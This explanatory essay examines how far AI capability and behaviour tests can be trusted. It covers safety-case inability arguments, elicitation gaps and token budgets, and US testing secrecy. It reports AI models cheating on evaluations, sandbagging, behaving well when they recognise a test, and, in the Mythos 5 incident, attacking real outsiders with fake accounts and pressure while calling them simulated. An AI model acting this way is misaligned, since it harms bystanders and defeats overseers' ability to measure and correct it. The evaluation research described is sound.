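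Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, identify exactly which evidence can polarize two people. It must be either "equivocal" or "unbalanced". Equivocal evidence supports a claim under one background assumption and counts against it under the other. Unbalanced evidence is more likely under one background assumption than under the other, whether or not the claim is true.

A plain negative result usually lowers the probability that a model is dangerous, but the size of the drop depends on the test's sensitivity. Suppose a harmless model tests negative 95% of the time. If the test is strong, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a dangerous model tests negative 10% of the time, so the result should lower a reader's estimate a lot. If the test is weak, with a sensitivity of 0.1, a dangerous model tests negative 90% of the time, so the result should lower the estimate only slightly.

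A clean result could raise the estimate of risk only for a reader who is nearly certain that a dangerous model would conceal its ability. For that reader, a clean result might be slightly more likely from a dangerous model than from a harmless one, because harmless models sometimes set off false alarms. But the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the test's specificity, which comes to 1.05 here. The result could therefore move this reader from 50% to at most 51.3%, which is too small a change to justify becoming much more afraid.

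The joint reports, however, contained more than negative results. The report on Sonnet combined modest capability scores with safeguards that were easy to bypass, which closely resembles a case Benoît and Dubra discuss. In a 1991 study by Plous, people read about a false alarm that put American nuclear forces on heightened readiness for three minutes before officials caught the mistake. Both those who already thought nuclear deterrence kept the country safe and those who thought the opposite became more confident in their views. The first group could reasonably think that reliable safeguards matter most, and the second that the system should not have malfunctioned.

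The Sonnet report could cause rational polarization. A reader who thinks a lack of skill keeps AI models from doing harm can take comfort in the scores, while a reader who expects the skill to arrive soon anyway, and thinks safeguards will then have to hold, can reasonably become more worried about the next few years.

It is harder to explain why whole groups split along the lines of their earlier opinions. If views on safeguards had nothing to do with views on danger, as many pairs of people would converge as diverge. Benoît and Dubra show that a population polarizes only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to what its members have already seen. The earlier evidence will then have left those who care most about safeguards more worried than the others. Experts who know the same body of evidence are especially prone to polarizing. The theory suggests that specialists who have read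 many reports of low scores and broken safeguards should split further over another one. An unfamiliar kind of evidence, such as a trial of whether novices do better in a laboratory with a model's help, should not divide them in the same systematic way.

None of this proves that real readers are rational. Jern and colleagues say only that their explanations of the old experiments are plausible, not that participants reasoned that way. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) concludes that polarization is inherently less likely than not. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can push rational people towards opposite extremes on several issues at once, but that some stronger forms of polarization are inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, objects that, on standard assumptions, nobody can rationally foresee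 which way their own opinion will drift, although people do this all the time. He thinks such drift can be rational, and he gives up the standard assumptions to defend it. Only surveys can show how people responded to the tests.

### The inability argument

Developers who release a model after clean tests rely on an inference of the same kind, from failure on tests to safety in the world. Safety researchers have tried to spell it out in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and six British industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the term inability argument for the claim that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed every restriction. To make the argument from capability tests,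 a developer has to defend five claims:

- A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous work, that any model capable of the real thing would pass.
- The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities a model has.
- The model will go on failing throughout its period of use, even if it learns or people modify it.
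- The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

In Bayesian terms, the claim about modification concerns how long the result stays true, and the other four are reasons to believe the test's sensitivity is high. Clymer and colleagues also explain why positive results are easier to establish than negative ones. A developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by having it complete the tasks, whereas a failure may only mean the testers used the wrong prompt.

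Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. The worried observer described earlier puts the chance that safeguards fail at 90% and the chance that serious harm follows at 10%. If the chance that the model has the capability starts at 50%, it would have to fall to 1.1% to meet the 0.1% limit, which requires a test with a sensitivity of about 99%. The optimist, who puts the chance of harm at 1% and the chance of the capability at 5%, is at 0.045% before anyone runs a test. A clean result from an ordinary test would leave the worried observer above the limit, and the optimist is already below it, so the result could change a decision only for someone whose estimates fall between theirs.

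Developers can strengthen the argument with a margin of safety, by showing that a model fails much easier versions of the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues cite GPT-2, a 2019 model so weak that it is clearly harmless without subtle testing. The 2024 results offered a small margin, since every model the institutes tested failed the 16 hardest Cybench challenges. Even so, if those 16 were a random sample of equally hard challenges, the 95% upper limit on the share a model could solve would be 17%. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests strong on the confidence they can provide, but weak on how well they will work for much more powerful systems. They expected developers to turn to control arguments, which hold that the restrictions around a capable system prevent it from doing harm.

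Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), some of them at UK AISI, applied the inability argument to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template starts with the easiest routes to harm, such as a technical non-expert using a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could, because a model that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones. The developer then picks proxy tasks, tests the model in several set-ups and lists "defeaters", or ways the argument might fail. The upgraded Sonnet solved five of UK AISI's 14 apprentice tasks. To judge whether that supports an inability argument, a developer would need to know how human apprentices and non-experts do on the same tasks, and how much the model helps the non-experts.

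Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit on risk because they thought that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably, and that attaching test scores to one would suggest false rigour. The same objection applies to claiming that a test's sensitivity is 0.9. Such numbers are useful for finding out what two people disagree about, but much less useful as measurements of danger. Goemans and colleagues also warn that their template does not guarantee safety. Similarly, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument but does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

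In 2024 developers still relied mainly on this argument to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Two years later, outside reviewers examined one such case from Google DeepMind, which held that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that the company had not proved that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, that its situational-awareness tests were narrow, and that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. The last point also weakens the zero-success limit, which rises from 26% to 63% if ten failed tasks amount to only three independent ones.

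The counter-case also holds that observing a model's behaviour from outside can't, on its own, give enough assurance for a decision with very high stakes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) revises the DeepMind case to rely on control measures. It concludes that many of the listed defeaters "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" and that there is a strong case for removing the inability part altogether. Those criticisms concern scheming, where the model may have a reason to fail the test. They have less force when a plainly weak model fails a hacking task, especially if it still fails after a human operator has given it the right strategy.

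## Why a test can miss what a model can do

A model can fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the testers did not bring the skill out. Elicitation means bringing out a model's skills through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing power or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brings out and what determined users could bring out. A reader who thinks the gap is wide should assign the test a low sensitivity, which moves the likelihood ratio of a negative result towards 1.

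In both joint reports, US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that their tests could miss some of what a model can do. They had access to each model only for a limited period, and they expected users to find better techniques after release. They also spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. They warned that their scores might understate what the models could do with more spending, but did not estimate by how much. Other researchers' estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to a sevenfold difference in the length of task a model can finish.

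### An early estimate

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so they converted each one into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The conversion takes four steps:

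1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance again with the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the "compute-equivalent gain".

One example is Toolformer, a small model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those questions the tools improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold would have.

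Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. When a technique needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so someone who can't afford to build a leading model might still afford to improve one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated both figures and said that policy may need to anticipate such improvements.

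No one can use the factor of five to correct a hacking score, though. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Many techniques help with only a narrow range of tasks. One produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to report the tasks on which it works. By late 2024, the government testers were already using several of the surveyed techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, tools and agents, so part of the gap that the survey measured had closed.

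### What a short test can try

Changing the prompt is the easiest first step in drawing out what a model can do. In the 2023 survey, asking a model to think step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, with no extra training. A short test can catch obvious failures of prompting, as the institutes did with their practice tasks, but their limited testing period did not let them reproduce the trial and error of many users over many months.

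Tools can change the result of a test. Upgraded Sonnet beat the human experts on DNA and protein sequences when it had bioinformatics software, but scored well below them without it. If US AISI had tested the model without tools, the most notable capability result in the first joint report would have been negative. Testers can supply general tools quickly, and the institutes gave their agents a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code. Testers can't easily supply the specialised software that a serious attacker might spend months writing.

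The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it those tools and lets it work in many steps. The institutes used a simple loop, and for o1 they added basic ways to recover from faulty tool calls. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version of o1 with better tool use might score higher on many of their tests, and they made no claims about other versions. To apply the results to the o1 that the public received, readers had to assume that the early version was similar enough. The more elaborate scaffolds that users build can help a great deal. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from one programming agent at more than 10, but it also made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

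It is easy to give a model more attempts. On Cybench, o1 solved 35% of the challenges in an average single attempt and 45% when it had ten. The best reference model went from 30% to 35%, so counting ten attempts instead of one doubled o1's lead from 5 points to 10. Extra attempts are less useful outside hacking, because an attacker may not know right away which one worked. Someone following a laboratory procedure, for example, may not find out for a long time.

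In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at UK AISI, measured how much models gain from being told whether their answers are right. They let six models submit repeated answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated answers added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. The researchers credited each model with its best answer. Crediting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks, so generous elicitation can overstate what a user would get in practice.

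In the joint reports, the 2024 testers changed prompts, tools and environments but did not train the models further. Further training would have required the developer's cooperation, a set of worked examples of the dangerous task, and time. The inability argument of Clymer and colleagues depends on a model failing even after such training, so the joint reports could not have supported that argument on their own. The omission is less serious for models that people can reach only through a company's website or programming interface, because most attackers can't freely retrain those either, but much more serious for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public or stolen.

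### How much a larger budget adds

Testers usually limit how long an agent can work, to keep costs down and results comparable. In 2024 US AISI stopped each hacking attempt after 100 messages. Many testers now set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, directly measures what a test can miss when it limits the tokens a model may use. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on a subset of AISI's private hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The agents could summarise their earlier work to avoid running out of context. They solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. An average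 run at the full limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

UK AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget would raise the sensitivity of a ten-attempt test from 40%, as calculated earlier, to 97%.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The institute had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and at that pace a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though, because the longest task in the suite takes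 a person 12 hours. UK AISI has also said that the newest models solve the longest tasks almost every time, so the suite can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, and these matter most to readers worried about serious attacks. UK AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work.

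Outside hacking the picture is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues took the budget that published evaluations usually allow on five benchmarks, raised it, and averaged the gain over six models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
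| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large but uncertain, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. The software gains look small partly because the usual budget was already high. When UK AISI started from 1 million tokens, raising the budget to 10 million increased software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within a tiny budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak.

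Hacking is therefore the field where a tight token budget is most likely to hide what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues also used UK AISI's data on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. But the effect depends on the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rises with spending, but far from uniformly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran into its token limit on Cybench but gained almost nothing from a much higher limit, apparently because it used the extra tokens without making progress.

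This evidence gives some support to the 2024 results. According to UK AISI, extra budget rarely changed results on hacking tasks until recently, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. So the 100-message limit probably hid less of Sonnet's ability than it would of a 2026 model's. This argument is weaker for o1, which was still solving new challenges late in its allowance, and it doesn't apply to tests of the newest models at the old settings.

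### When a model cheats

Sometimes a test has enough time and money but still gives no usable number. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses a suite of programming tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

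GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden tests would check. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The time horizon then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

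| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures can understate a model's skill, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Cheating can also be evidence of hacking ability, since finding hidden source code on a computer that should not reveal it is itself a hacking skill.

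METR relied instead on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but it is based mostly on what METR already believed about the pace of progress and on the developer's figures. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, another team using the same tasks with different prompts might have got a different result.

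### Hidden ability

Both the testers and the model can contribute to the gap. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested, and sandbagging means that it deliberately underperforms on a test.

UK AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when the prompt tells them to. Showing that a model does so without being told to is harder, because a poor score looks the same whatever the cause. *why did my model do that* examines one suspicious case, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and finds its behaviour consistent with confusion about what the user wanted. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case objected that the company had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

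If a model fails a test on purpose, the obvious remedy is further training, since rewarding success should make it stop failing. But a developer making the inability argument must also establish whether such training reliably recovers hidden abilities.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more immediate problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill. A hacking challenge measures whether a model can break into a computer, and a model that recognises the challenge has to underperform to spoil the result. A behaviour test measures whether the model will break in without authorisation. A model that recognises this test can spoil the result just by behaving well until it ends, and it may not intend to deceive anyone.

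### Real people mistaken for simulations

In July 2026 UK AISI learned that the reverse confusion can occur. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute tested hacking ability under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The technical report, which the blogger Willison quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

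Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst of them. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target by corrupting software the target uses. It submitted a malicious change to an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the testers had invented them.

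In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly the model held this belief. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was live. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it directly about the maintainer.

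With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave plainly bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The researchers counted how often it used each of 15 invalid arguments. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. All the invalid arguments the researchers observed favoured a simulated maintainer. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the conclusions always allowed the model to continue with its task. They hypothesise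 that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to details of the training.

The experiment also shows that testers can't replace a long task with a few questions. Six of the seven models in one comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. They would have passed a test made up only of questions. The size of the mismatch between what models said and did depended on the wording. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear mismatch in only three models.

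Bad reasoning can mislead human overseers as well as the model. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. The company also says its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour at UK AISI, according to The Indian Express. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents, but only the first describes a failure that Anthropic found.

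### Better behaviour or better guesses

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The instructions named the permitted targets, and the easiest way forward often led to somebody else's software. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated:

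| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
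| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |

The two zeros at the bottom are not equally reassuring. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack where the obstacles are lower. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which sounds much better. But Anthropic's newer models were also far more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, and when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 came from better behaviour and how much from models getting better at guessing that they were being tested.

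Anthropic had a similar problem in its own tests. In a simulated copy of a different Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the setting was simulated. These results don't show how the two models would have acted in a real setting.

A model's belief that it is being tested can bias a behaviour test in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more freely than it would in the real world, which makes it look worse than it is. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated. Models sometimes hold that belief in real settings too. Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated, and OpenAI found signs of the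 same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test should not be given the same weight as evidence.

Small changes to a test's set-up can matter as much as the model's awareness of being tested. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 runs in 50 to 4 in 49. In separate sabotage tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not go rogue when it started on a fresh research task, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. UK AISI reported that when testers instead started the model part of the way towards sabotage,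 it actively continued 7% of the time. Testers who had tried only the fresh start would have reported no sabotage. UK AISI asked readers to treat its sabotage results with caution, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

### Why recognition is worse than bad luck

Repeating a test makes it less likely that a dangerous model passes by luck, but it doesn't help if the model recognises every version. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a dangerous model recognises behaviour tests and acts well in them, and that a test catches any other dangerous model 90% of the time. One test then has an 18% chance of catching a dangerous model. If the tests' results were independent, ten tests would all miss a dangerous model about 14% of the time. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, and if this holds for all ten, they would all miss a dangerous model 80%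 of the time. If harmless models always pass, a reader who starts with a 50% estimate that the model is dangerous should lower it to about 12% after ten passes in the first case, but only to 44% in the second.

The problem gets worse if more capable models are better at recognising tests. UK AISI found more simulation awareness in each successive OpenAI model, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and more awareness of alignment tests in recent Anthropic models. If that continues, behaviour tests will be least able to detect problems in the models people fear most, and scores could improve either because models are safer or because they are better at recognising tests.

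Mythos 5 does not fit this pattern. It attacked outsiders more often than any other model in the comparison but rarely suspected that it was in an alignment test, and the simulated tests detected the problem easily. The most dangerous model could also be the best at spotting tests. The 2026 results make this more plausible but don't show that it has happened.

METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI could also catch more serious misbehaviour. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An optimist can fairly object that good and bad behaviour can't both be evidence of danger. Testers can answer most of this objection by separately measuring how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour should lower the estimate of risk considerably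 if the model shows little sign of recognising the test, and only slightly if it recognises the test most of the time.

### What testers can do about it

The simplest remedy already in use is for the developer to supply a version of the model without its safeguards, as companies often do for the American centre. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol along with its raw reasoning, and UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with the filters against hacking switched off. Results from such a model show what it could do if the safeguards failed. They overstate what an ordinary user would get, and Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked much of what they saw.

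As the July incident showed, a model tested with real internet access and few restrictions can reach real people. A simulation protects them, but the model may recognise that it is in one. To make their simulation more realistic, Souly and colleagues gave the AI system that simulated the outside world tools for getting small details right, such as file fingerprints, and let it go back and correct its mistakes. Astra still stated in most runs of the later comparison that its results were fabricated.

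Longer access and larger budgets would close much of the ordinary elicitation gap. In the joint reports, the institutes said they could draw clearer conclusions from tests that lasted longer, used more resources, tried more agent designs and followed a model after its release. UK AISI now runs its strongest tests at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. Readers can use the same check. If the model has stopped solving new tasks, a failure is good evidence that it lacks the skill, at least with that scaffold. If it is still solving more as the budget grows, its score is only a lower limit.

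Money should not be the main obstacle in hacking tests. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $7,000, which even the American centre could afford. But the cost rises quickly for harder tasks, because each equal gain in the success rate requires doubling the tokens again.

When testers can't close the gap, developers can allow for it. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one that looks hazardous. For example, suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person 14 hours. If UK AISI's figures hold, the measures should start when a test with a small budget shows the model reliably completing tasks of about 2 hours. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because the measured gap is sevenfold for hacking and close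 to zero for medical questions, and it changes with each generation of models. People worried about AI risk will want a buffer for the worst case, and optimists will object that it would restrict many harmless models.

None of these remedies shows whether a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and they acknowledge that both come from the system under investigation and are hard to verify. Inspecting the internal calculations that produce a model's words could in principle show that it has recognised a test even when it writes nothing about it. METR wants to know whether models are simply learning to evade their developers' monitoring, and it thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. For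 GPT-5.6 Sol, the access METR described consisted of a set-up guide, written answers from OpenAI, and use of the model and its raw reasoning through a programming interface.

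## What the governments withhold, and what outsiders can infer

Outsiders need to know how the testers ran a test to judge how much it could have missed. The two joint reports of 2024 contained most of that information. The American centre has published very little about the other models it has tested, and in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing model assessments.

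### What the public record leaves out

Even the joint reports published only the American biology results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This matters because the American questions covered ordinary laboratory work, and outsiders can't tell whether the British tests dealt more directly with weapons or how the model did on them.

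Outsiders can infer a little from what Anthropic did. The company had the institutes' findings before the release and rated the model at AI Safety Level 2, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. Anthropic adds special protections against weapons misuse at the next level. It seems unlikely that the company would have released the model if the British biology findings were alarming, but it was judging its own product against its own threshold, so the release is only weak reassurance.

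UK AISI also keeps many of its tasks private, including 32 of the 47 hacking challenges it set Sonnet. One reason is that models may otherwise learn the answers in training, which would inflate their scores. An outsider judging a negative result worries less about inflated scores than about whether the tasks fairly represented real attacks, and has to take UK AISI's word for how hard an "apprentice" task is.

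The gaps in the American record are much larger. By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not list them when it announced the figure. In a letter the following month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited two that the centre had published, in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With the two joint reports, that makes four. Budd was giving examples, so there may be others, but even 20 published evaluations would be less than half of those completed.

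Those four reports are also an odd sample. The Commerce Department had told the centre to assess rival countries' AI, and the centre did not need DeepSeek's consent because anyone can download the company's models. As Budd notes, the centre also compared Chinese models with American ones, so readers could learn something about the American models too. But none of the four was a pre-release test of an American model from 2025 or 2026, and the newest American model any of them set out to assess is o1, from December 2024.

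The o1 report also seems to have been the last that the two institutes published jointly on a single model. Neither Budd nor the Associated Press, which looked at the centre's work in November 2026, mentions a later one, though neither set out to list joint work. The two bodies still have an agreement, at least on paper, to share research and model testing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so they may have kept exchanging results privately.

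### How the American reports stopped

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that told several agencies to set up a classified process to measure the hacking ability of advanced models. According to Budd, it also let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. About a week later The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre kept testing models internally. The White House also had it take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though a press-release service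 still carries the text.

The Journal's unnamed sources described a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Others were upset because they thought the order had given a new group work the centre already did. The dispute arose from worry about models that can carry out cyber-attacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, but nothing in the account suggests that a particular test result prompted the halt.

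Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He welcomed a role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". His argument was more about competition than safety. He said open findings help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order called for. The framework consists of cybersecurity assessments, carried out before a model's wider release, that gauge what it could do in an attack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,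 keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders told that a model did well under this framework therefore can't tell what it did well at. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped.

A dispute over who tests first followed in September, when a request from Cairncross's office briefly kept new models from UK AISI. According to Mint, a senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

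The official's reason makes sense for a model good at finding software flaws, because any government would want to repair its own systems first. But the American centre had stopped publishing and UK AISI had not, so a long American review would have delayed the government report that outsiders were most likely to see. On 9 October, two days before news that the administration had dropped the request, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. These reports will inform officials, but they will help outsiders only if somebody publishes them.

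The centre still wasn't publishing in November, when the White House did not answer specific questions about it from the Associated Press. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the AP that officials should publicly explain such consequential decisions.

The centre still publishes advice on how to run and report tests, though it withholds its own results. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system's help than without it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced an earlier draft, which aimed to make evaluations more transparent and easier to reproduce.

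UK AISI continued to publish in 2026, releasing its work on token budgets, its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations, and an account of how its own tests led models to attack real people on the internet. Its willingness to publish embarrassing information about itself gives readers some reason to trust it.

The developers' documents show a similar contrast. Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from the American centre. Transformer concludes that the British institute is better at this work, but the difference could also come from what each body allows companies to publish.

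### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

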